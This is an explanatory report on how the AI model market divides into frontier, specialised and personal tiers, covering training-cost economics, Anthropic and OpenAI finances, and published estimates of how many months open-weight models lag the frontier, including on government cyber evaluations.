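# Frontier, specialised and personal AI models: the structure of the AI ecosystem and what it means for safety

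## Three kinds of AI model and how to tell them apart

AI models range from the largest, which a handful of companies train at enormous cost, to small ones that run on a laptop. Many observers expect this ecosystem to settle into three tiers. A few companies would build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date. More organisations would have specialised models, trained or adapted to do one kind of work well. Individuals would have personal models, which act for their user and are either run by that user or adapted to them.

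The arrangement matters for safety because anyone who wants to test, restrict or withdraw a model has to go through whoever controls it. That is one company if the model exists only on its developer's computers, but it can be thousands of people if the model has been copied widely. The three tiers are still a hypothesis about how a young market will develop. Gahntz's (2026) analysis of that market, *Who Wins AI?*, starts from the premise that its structure is not settled, and plenty of existing models fit two tiers at once.

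### The basic terms

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a caption. Engineers train it on a very large number of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to reduce its errors. Most parameters are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of the network.

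The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters. Many large models now have two parameter counts, total and active, because they are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token (a word or a piece of one). The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much calculation each token takes.

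Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations and commonly estimate six operations per active parameter per token of training text. A model with 40 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Most training compute usually goes into pre-training, the first stage, in which developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, known as a compute threshold.

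Post-training is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or improve it at particular tasks. In one form, fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In another, reinforcement learning, they score the model's own attempts at a task and adjust it towards the attempts that scored well. The model they start from is called the base model. Some writers use that term only for a model that has been pre-trained and nothing more, but developers can also adapt a finished model. Post-training generally takes far less compute than pre-training, so a company that cannot afford to train a frontier model can still make a capable specialised one.

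Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues describe cases in which as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to produce a highly capable student. Since the student needs only the teacher's outputs, distillation works even when the teacher's developer keeps its parameters secret. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, because it requires a stronger model that already exists.

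Most people use large models through a hosted service, where the model runs on a provider's computers and users send it requests over the internet. An application programming interface (API) lets other software send those requests, so a shop's customer-service chatbot may depend on a model that the shop has never had a copy of. A model is closed if people can use it only through a service that its developer controls or licenses.

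An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the developer must also publish the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that a model can be open-weight whether or not its training data, training code or licence are open. Many companies sell access to open-weight models over an API, so a hosted model is not necessarily closed.

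People often confuse AI models with the systems built from them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several OpenAI models with a chat window, web access and other software. People who talk about "their AI" nearly always mean a system.

### Capability, training and control

Three separate facts are relevant to a model's tier: how capable and general it is, who trained or adapted it, and who runs it and can switch it off.

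Capability is the hardest of these to pin down, because the frontier moves and the border between general and specialised is vague. A model can drop out of the frontier without changing, because a better one appears. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as its example of "narrow" AI built for a defined set of tasks. Bengio and colleagues list its successor, AlphaFold 3, under general-purpose AI, because scientists can adapt such models to various problems in molecular biology. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the narrower one seems more useful for sorting models into tiers, since a model that can be adapted to many problems in molecular biology is still no use for drafting a contract.

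A model often has more than one developer. One company may pre-train it, a second may post-train it for programming or medicine, and a third may distil the result into a smaller model. Each can add or remove safeguards, and the last may know little about what the first did.

Control covers both running the model and being able to stop it. The developer of a closed model can end everyone's access in one step, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model. Each holder can delete their own copy, and a hosting company can close its service, but the developer cannot recall the parameters once people have downloaded them. A licence is a weaker kind of control because it gives the developer grounds to sue, which does not help stop a copy that somebody runs in private.

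"Frontier" and "specialised" describe a model's capability, while "personal" describes who controls it, or at least whom it serves. A model can therefore be both specialised and personal, and in principle even both frontier and personal. The division into three tiers holds only to the extent that capability and control go together in practice, with a few companies controlling the most capable models and individuals having less capable ones.

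### Three published versions of the picture

The oldest version of this classification has two parts rather than three. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, because training costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. Behind the frontier, they expected intense competition, much of it from open models. They thought one or a few producers might end up supplying the leading models, which many other firms would fine-tune or deploy. In this account, specialised models are mainly products built from another firm's general model.

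In *What comes next with open models* (March 2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, proposed three classes of model. The first is closed frontier models, which he expects to power the strongest agents for coding and office work. An agent is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The second is open frontier models, which are large open-weight models that compete in the same areas and do well at many jobs, though not all. Individuals run models of this class privately as assistants or companions, paying only for the electricity.

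Lambert's remaining class is small open models, each excellent at one to three tasks, which a closed agent would use as tools. If an agent repeats some step hundreds of times, a small model might do that step ten times faster and a hundred times more cheaply. Lambert was proposing this class more than describing an existing one, and complained that almost nobody was building such models and that developers still advertised their small models by scores on general tests.

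In a September 2026 column for the Korean business paper Herald Business, *AI시장, 세 갈래로 쪼개지고 있다* ("The AI market is splitting three ways"), Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT Sloan, divided the market differently, starting from what customers pay for. Tokens in a reply to a customer complaint and tokens in an assessment of a $100 million loan look identical on an API bill, but their economic value is very different. He therefore expects spending to divide into three markets.

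Cheap general AI would handle routine summarising, translation and basic coding. It would account for most tokens but earn little per token, and open-weight models would do much of the work. Frontier general AI would come from closed laboratories and be used for work that needs the best performance available, such as new research or cyber defence. The laboratories could charge more for it only while it outperformed the alternatives. Specialist AI under the customer's control would combine an open-weight model with a company's own records, expert judgements and data on which past decisions turned out well. Catalini's examples include adjusting insurance claims and underwriting loans. He argues that most corporate AI budgets should end up in this third category, but he supports this with reasoning, not spending data.

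| | Vipra and Korinek | Lambert | Catalini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the division | Competition among producers | Openness and size of models | Kind of work customers pay for |
| Large open-weight general model | One competitor among many behind the frontier | A class of its own | Cheap general AI, or the base for specialist AI |
| Specialised model | Downstream product of a leading general model | Small, open tool for a closed agent | The most valuable market, under the customer's control |
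| Model that one person runs | No separate place | One use of open frontier models | No separate place |

All three versions put a small group of very capable general models at the top, but they disagree about nearly everything below it. Lambert describes specialised models as small, cheap and subordinate to a closed agent, while Catalini considers them the most valuable kind of AI and says the reason to own one is to avoid depending on a closed laboratory. The personal tier has the weakest support, since none of the three versions gives it a class of its own, and Catalini's "customer" is a company rather than a person.

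Even Lambert's top category has become less distinct since he described it. In August, an investor wrote in Fortune (2026) that two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, performed at or near the frontier on several important benchmarks. If that is right, the difference between closed and open frontier models is becoming mostly a matter of control.

Gahntz goes further and leaves open whether there will be a single top tier. He describes four futures, which depend on whether models become interchangeable commodities and whether entering the market takes a lot of capital. In "Big AI", which is close to Vipra and Korinek's forecast, each generation needs more money, data and compute than the last. In "Specialized Frontiers", each niche has its own leader, so there is no single top tier. In "Generic AI", so many companies catch up that capable models are no longer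 scarce.

### Models that fit more than one tier

Composer 2.5 is a coding model from Cursor, which makes a programming tool now called Grok Build, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) names the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest account of the method, though it covers the preceding version, made from the same base. Cursor compared candidate base models partly by how well each predicted Cursor's own code. It then trained the chosen model further on a large body of data, mostly code, and used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulations of real Cursor sessions.

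Cursor calls Composer 2.5 a specialised model, which is accurate because the company trained it only for software engineering. It is also very large. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives it 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor reports coding scores close to those of leading general models.

The model doesn't fit neatly into either Lambert's or Catalini's classification. It is far too large to be one of Lambert's small tools, and too narrow and too closed for his other classes. It looks like Catalini's specialist AI, with an open-weight base and plenty of proprietary data, except that the customer does not control it. Handy AI's newsletter, *Model Drop*, lists it as available only in Cursor, so Cursor can withdraw it from every user, while Moonshot, which did the original pre-training,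 cannot. The product also need not stay built on Moonshot's Kimi. Cursor has said that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and a programmer might notice little change if Cursor switched to that model.

Meta's Muse Spark Open raises the opposite difficulty. Meta released this general-purpose model in October 2026, three days after a closed frontier model that Patience (2026), in *Edition 15* of his newsletter, ranks alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. A model of that size would normally need a data centre, but according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers.

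Two desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each have 1,024 gigabytes in total, or about 1.25 bytes for each of the model's 816 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format for large models, the weights would need 1,632 gigabytes, so the desktop version has to store them more compactly. Speed depends on the active parameters, so at one byte per parameter the computers must read about 42 gigabytes from memory to produce each token. Meta gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 1.2 terabytes a second, which allows at most about 28 tokens a second if the two machines work in turn. If every token needed all the parameters, the maximum would be about 1.5. Meta says it had the model fix bugs and add features in an open-source app entirely on such desktops, though this is the developer's own demonstration.

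Somebody who runs Muse Spark Open on their own desktops has a personal model in the full sense, and Meta cannot switch it off. If someone else uses the same weights through Together AI or another hosting company, that company runs the model. Fine-tuning the weights for tax law would produce a specialised model. The tiers therefore apply to particular copies of the model rather than to the file Meta published. Two desktops with that much memory are not ordinary household equipment, however. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* describes a more typical candidate for a personal model, Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics chip.

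A hosted assistant that remembers its user seems more personal than either of these, but in the simplest design all users share a model with the same parameters. The provider stores notes about each user's projects and habits and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. The assistant may also send messages or make purchases on the user's behalf. The provider therefore adapts the system to each user without changing the model, and it still runs the whole system.

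Catalini describes what this means for companies, and the argument extends fairly easily to individuals. A provider can promise to keep none of a customer's data and still raise prices, retire a model or tighten the rules of use. Customers who own their data are still locked in if they can't move the accumulated memory and customisation to another platform. The assistant may also use models from more than one developer. Patience describes Google's Gemini agent as including a router, software that chooses whether Gemini or Anthropic's Claude handles each request. Either company can then change how the assistant behaves, and the user may not know whose model handled a given request.

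A model's size does not determine its tier. Composer 2.5 is larger than Muse Spark Open but much narrower, and Muse Spark Open is 27 times the size of Muse Glimmer, yet both Muse models can run on a machine that fits on a desk. Capability does not determine the tier either, because a laboratory, a hosting company or one person at home can control the same weights. To be useful for oversight, a description must therefore state separately who controls the model. Readers can tell who could fix a fault in "a coding model that Cursor adapted from Moonshot's base and that only Cursor runs", but not in "a trillion-parameter model".

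## Why few companies build the most capable general models

The cost of training is the usual explanation for why so few companies build the most capable general models. A frontier developer pays for training before it sells anything, so the cost per customer is lower for a company with many customers.

### The cost argument

Suppose a developer spends F on making a model and c on serving each unit of output, and sells Q units. Its total cost is F + cQ, so its average cost per unit is F/Q + c. The more units it sells, the less the cost of making the model adds to the average cost of each one.

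In an invented example, a developer spends $1 billion on training (F) and $1 on computing for each million tokens it serves (c). If it sells a billion of these million-token units, training adds $1 to each and the average cost is $2. A rival with the same training and computing costs but a tenth of the sales spreads its $1 billion over 100 million units, so training adds $10 to each and the average cost is $11. At a price of $3, the larger company makes a profit of $1 billion and the smaller one loses $8 on every unit.

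Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several can. In the example, one firm could supply a billion units for $2 billion. Two firms with half the market each would spend $3 billion between them, because both would have to pay for training. Vipra and Korinek accept that a single producer would be the most efficient arrangement if it did not have market power.

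How much a single producer saves depends on the size of F relative to the market. If demand in the example grew to 100 billion units and training still cost $1 billion, the average cost would be $1.01 with one firm and $1.02 with two. That difference is negligible, so the market could support many developers. The argument for concentration therefore holds only if training costs grow along with demand. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate that the compute used to train large models was doubling about every ten months. Companies partly choose this growth. A better model is worth more in a bigger market, so the leading companies spend more on training, and newcomers have to match them.

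Vipra and Korinek also identify the cost of fine-tuning a model for a particular customer, which falls between F and c. It is far lower than the cost of pre-training, and the customer usually supplies the data. A hospital group, for example, already has records of its patients' treatment. The cost argument therefore applies to frontier models but much less to the specialised models that other companies make from them.

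### Other advantages of being large or early

A general model also has economies of scope, which means one company can serve several markets more cheaply than separate companies could. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a language model that can plan a holiday and check computer code. Each new use adds to Q while F hardly changes.

They were more cautious about first-mover advantages. In 2023 they judged that the market was growing quickly while the technology advanced in occasional jumps. They argued that under those conditions an early leader keeps its position only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. If models could improve themselves, they thought, progress would become fast and continuous, and only incumbents that invested even more up front would gain a lasting advantage.

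Several inputs are scarce as well. Researchers who can build frontier models take years to train, so a newcomer has to hire them from the leaders and pay them more. The best chips are expensive and in short supply. Large technology companies hold much of the useful data, including searches, emails and videos. Developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, published neither the size nor the architecture of GPT-4. These obstacles are much smaller for companies building less capable models, because older chips are good enough and more engineers know the methods. Vipra and Korinek's forecast of a tendency towards natural monopoly therefore covered only the top of the market.

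### What has happened since 2023

We can check that forecast against *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy. The brief tracks an "AI Economic Frontier", the best performance a customer can buy at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight, and models typically stayed there for only a few months. The eight include large technology companies and newer specialist AI firms, from both the United States and China. In January 2024, 9 companies were developing language models for reasoning, coding and similar work, and by April 2026 there were 47. The OECD's price index, which adjusts for quality, fell by nearly 80% between those dates.

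These numbers are evidence against a monopoly, but they don't show that eight companies build the most capable models. The OECD's frontier includes a cheap model of middling quality if nothing better is available at its price. Eight developers could therefore have models on that frontier while only two or three of them compete to build the most capable ones.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied actual purchases, using data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. On OpenRouter, the most-used model usually held its position for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models at the end of the study had existed ten months earlier.

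Some of this turnover comes from companies replacing their own models. When Anthropic released a new model in its Sonnet family, it drew demand mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' sales. A top-ten list can therefore change completely while the same companies keep their customers. The number of model creators on OpenRouter did rise from 43 to 85 during 2025, but most of the entrants specialised in open models.

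The market for frontier models is therefore better described as a contested oligopoly than as a monopoly. A monopolist has no close competitor, so it can raise its price or put off improvements and lose few customers. An oligopoly has a few sellers, and each has to consider how the others will respond. It is contested if the sellers keep taking business from one another. Economists call a market contestable if newcomers can also enter it. The OECD lists low switching costs, limited gatekeeping and no exclusionary behaviour as conditions for contestability.

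OpenRouter customers can easily switch between models, but it is hard for a new company to enter the frontier market because it cannot recover its training costs if it fails. Customers of frontier developers therefore get some of the benefits of competition, such as falling prices, even though very few companies are able to compete.

A lead of only a few months makes it even harder to recover the training cost. In the invented example, a developer that charges $3 per unit earns $2 above the cost of serving it, so it must sell 500 million units to pay for training. Suppose that competitors catch up and push the price down to about $1, the cost of serving. If that takes a year, the developer has a year to sell those units, but if it takes three months, it must sell them four times as fast. Rapid turnover can therefore limit the field to companies with enough customers or capital to survive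 a short lead, rather than make room for more.

The OECD worries most about the markets that supply AI developers. It reports that Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI graphics chips in 2023, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Many companies that own data centres also sell models or the software people use to access them, so even if model prices are falling, these companies could favour their own products or give competitors worse terms.

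### The finances of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results for the third quarter of 2026 are a more direct check on the cost argument. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes its Anthropic figures from the company's filing for its share sale. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compiles the OpenAI figures from press reports based on investor documents and unnamed sources.

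| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. Anthropic's adjusted margin excludes the costs of share-based pay and of matching employees' donations. With those costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

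OpenAI's results fit the simple model fairly well. Its revenue rose by almost half and its margin improved, although it still had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. For 2025 as a whole, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 of cost for every dollar of revenue. These figures come from an audited statement that became public through press reports.

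Anthropic's results fit less well. Its revenue rose by 47% in one quarter, which should have raised its margin by spreading fixed costs over more sales, but its adjusted margin fell. Nolan reports that the company attributed the fall to having to buy computing capacity on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Some of that capacity may have gone to training, so the accounts do not isolate the cost of serving customers. Still, they suggest that c is neither negligible nor constant. When chips are scarce, a developer that grows quickly may pay more for each additional unit of capacity, which offsets some of the advantage of size.

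Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is roughly a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that Anthropic would need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the full amount.

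Long contracts lower c in the cost equation, because the company pays less for each unit of computing, but they raise its fixed costs, because it owes the money whether or not customers come. If the other leading developers also sign long contracts, the market will move closer to the conditions for natural monopoly than when they rented capacity as needed. A newcomer would have to pay for a training run and also compete with companies that have secured cheap computing for years.

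Few companies can raise this kind of money. Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the sale, the company had already raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Investors have so far funded several frontier developers at once, which is one reason high fixed costs have not yet produced a monopoly. If investors became less willing to do this, the number of frontier developers could fall even if the technology stayed the same.

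Williams lists Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Broadcom among the suppliers Anthropic has committed to pay. Google and SpaceXAI also train competing models, so either can lose a customer to Anthropic and still earn money from the computing that Anthropic uses to serve that customer.

### Who gets the use and who gets the money

Open-weight models have gained a large share of use on OpenRouter, the one market with good public data. Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025 these models cost about 90% less than closed models that performed equally well on benchmarks, but consistently had less than 30% of the tokens. Many customers were evidently paying for something the benchmarks didn't measure.

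That had changed by June 2026. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on an investor's blog, reports that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be assigned to either open-weight or closed models.

The post does not break down revenue by model type, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose open models still sell at a tenth of the price of closed ones. Of every 1,000 tokens, 691 come from open models and 309 from closed ones. The 691 open-model tokens would bring in as much money as 69 closed-model tokens, giving open models about 18% of the revenue. The true figure may well be lower, because the 90% discount applies to models of equal quality, and many customers pay for closed models that are better than any open one.

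OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are mostly software developers who can change models easily, whereas large companies often buy directly from a frontier developer or through a cloud provider. OpenRouter handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025. Even at a generous $10 per million tokens, that comes to about $1 billion for the year, less than the $1.4 billion Anthropic made in revenue in the third quarter alone. The OpenRouter figures are good evidence that customers who can switch easily now use open models for most of their tokens, but they are little evidence of what share of all AI spending goes to open models.

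### Whether closed developers can keep charging more

In June 2026, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* that the best closed models would keep their high margins. The main evidence was coding agents, which Lambert considered the first very large market where customers continue to pay a substantial premium for better intelligence. People who depend on a coding agent for work can see that they get more done with a better one. Lambert would have paid $2,000 a month for the tools available then.

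Part of the argument is that a closed developer designs the model, its surrounding software and the computers it runs on to work together, while an open-weight model has to work in many different settings. If models eventually became good enough that more intelligence was of little use, closed developers could still compete on speed or energy use. Lambert counted only Anthropic and OpenAI among the best closed developers, thought it reasonable to expect Google to catch up, and predicted an oligopoly similar to today's cloud market.

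Lambert did not expect these companies to take most of the money in AI. Several companies can offer each part of an open-model service, including hosting and fine-tuning, so competition pushes prices down towards cost. Businesses would pick an open model that was good enough for a particular task and keep it, because replacing it is expensive. Lambert expected this market to become worth more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but with the revenue spread across many companies.

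Open-weight models limit what companies can charge for closed ones. A sensible customer will pay no more for a closed model than the price of the best open alternative plus the value of the better result. Suppose a programming job costs $10 with a closed model and $1 with an open one, and the programmer's time costs $100 an hour. The closed model is worth buying if it saves the programmer more than about five and a half minutes. For a translation that both models do equally well, the closed model is worth no more than the open one.

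This limit matters more as open models improve. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anybody had used DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. But they judged that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Lambert's argument depends most on these tasks.

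*Closed Source vs Open Source AI*, an essay by an industry commentator, adds that corporate buyers will switch models because they have procurement departments and build systems that use several models. Their past behaviour only partly supports this. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model. They seem to have been trying out alternatives more than dividing work between models.

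The accounts from late 2026 do not settle the matter either. Dina repeats a press report that "aggressive price cuts" helped OpenAI's revenue to recover. According to Nolan, price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. This is real pressure on prices, but revenue still grew by more than $5 billion, and competition between the two companies may explain the cuts as much as open models do. Anthropic's 15% margin is calculated after research and training costs, so its margin on each token sold must be higher. Lambert's prediction looks reasonable for coding and other difficult work, but the price limit already seems to apply to routine tasks.

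A weakness of this objection is that someone has to keep paying for the open models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (July 2026) observes that finding out what works is expensive, and that developers who distil closed models largely rely on research their competitors paid for. In the cost equation, such a developer has a much smaller F, so it can sell at a price that would not have covered the original research. If this removed most of the leaders' profits, they would have less reason to pay for the next advance, and developers of open models would have less to copy.

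Closed developers can also protect themselves. Lambert expects them to offer their best models first in their own products and only later through the API, partly to make distillation harder. How much they can charge will then depend on how long their competitors take to catch up.

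## How fast capability spreads from the frontier

Capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it appears in a wider class of models, such as those anyone can download. For the best open-weight models, most estimates from 2026 fall between two and eight months. During that time, every company that controls the capability can monitor its users and withdraw their access.

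### How capability spreads

Capability spreads most slowly through cheaper training. Chips do more arithmetic per dollar each year, and researchers find methods that need less arithmetic for the same result. If the cost of reaching a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that cost $100 million will cost about $11 million after two years and $1 million after just over four.

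*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two ways that falling training costs affect competition. The "access effect" is that more organisations can afford to train a model of a given performance. The "performance effect" is that every organisation, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

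If the cost of training a given model falls by two-thirds in a year, a university with $10 million to spend can train a model that would have cost $30 million the year before, and a company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $3 billion. Capability spreads, but the company still has 100 times the university's effective budget. Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that the biggest spenders will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They wanted those developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they learn, and governments to prepare for those capabilities to become widely available.

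The example also shows that a lag in time differs from a gap in performance. At a constant budget, the university needs about 4.2 years to reach the company's original level. If both double their spending every year, effective budgets grow sixfold a year and the lag falls to about 2.6 years, but the company's budget is still 100 times larger. The lag can therefore shrink because the whole field is moving faster, even if the followers are no closer to the leader.

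An open-weight release spreads capability much more abruptly, because everyone else then pays only to run the model, which can cost very little. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on long simulated cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

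How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends partly on when their developers choose to release the weights. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu) said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay is short compared with a lag of several months.

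Distillation shortens the lag because those companies can train their own models on a frontier model's outputs as soon as they can buy access to it, though the trained models may pick up unwanted traits along with the skills. Better consumer hardware and more capable small models then bring these capabilities to individuals.

### Measurements of general capability

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best models of any kind since January. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for models). For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and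 GPT-5.5.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a simpler method and a different index. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December.

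A much longer estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

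p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

On CAISI's scale, a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, had roughly 12 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

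Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag of six months for a newer model. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

The best estimate for models that individuals can run at home dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single top-of-the-range gaming graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch fitted one trend line to the best of these small models and another to the best models of any size, then measured the average time between the lines. The lag was 6 to 7 months on two exam-style benchmarks and a combined index, but 12 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

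Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject up to October 2026, has no newer estimate for a single card. In 2025, the LM Arena scores of the small models were rising by 125 points a year and those of frontier models by 80, so the lag may have shrunk since. But Epoch warned that developers were more likely to have optimised small models for particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in real use longer than estimated.

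### Measurements of cyber capability

Governments have focused most on the lag in cyber capability, because a model that can find security flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. In AISI's July report, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks that each needed a specific skill such as reverse engineering. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had previously measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

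AISI regarded the simulated attacks as weaker evidence, because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether a model had stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. But the simulations seem closer to what an attacker needs. In "The Last Ones", for example, a model must complete 32 steps of an attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) used the same simulation. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a separate test of developing exploits for known flaws in the software behind Chrome, the leading American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The assessment doesn't give a lag in months, partly because it was preliminary and Kimi K3's overall cyber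 score came from a single benchmark.

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, three months earlier. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The lag is therefore about three months if one success is enough, and longer if the model has to be reliable. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, but in a real network each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

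In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used a cyber version of Epoch's index and estimated that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on it, was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became available in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July.

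| What researchers compared | Published | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best model for one gaming card, several benchmarks (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Best open-weight models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects (CAISI) | May 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, four subjects (CAISI) | July 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
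| GLM-5.3, cyber (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | December 2026 | About 5 months |
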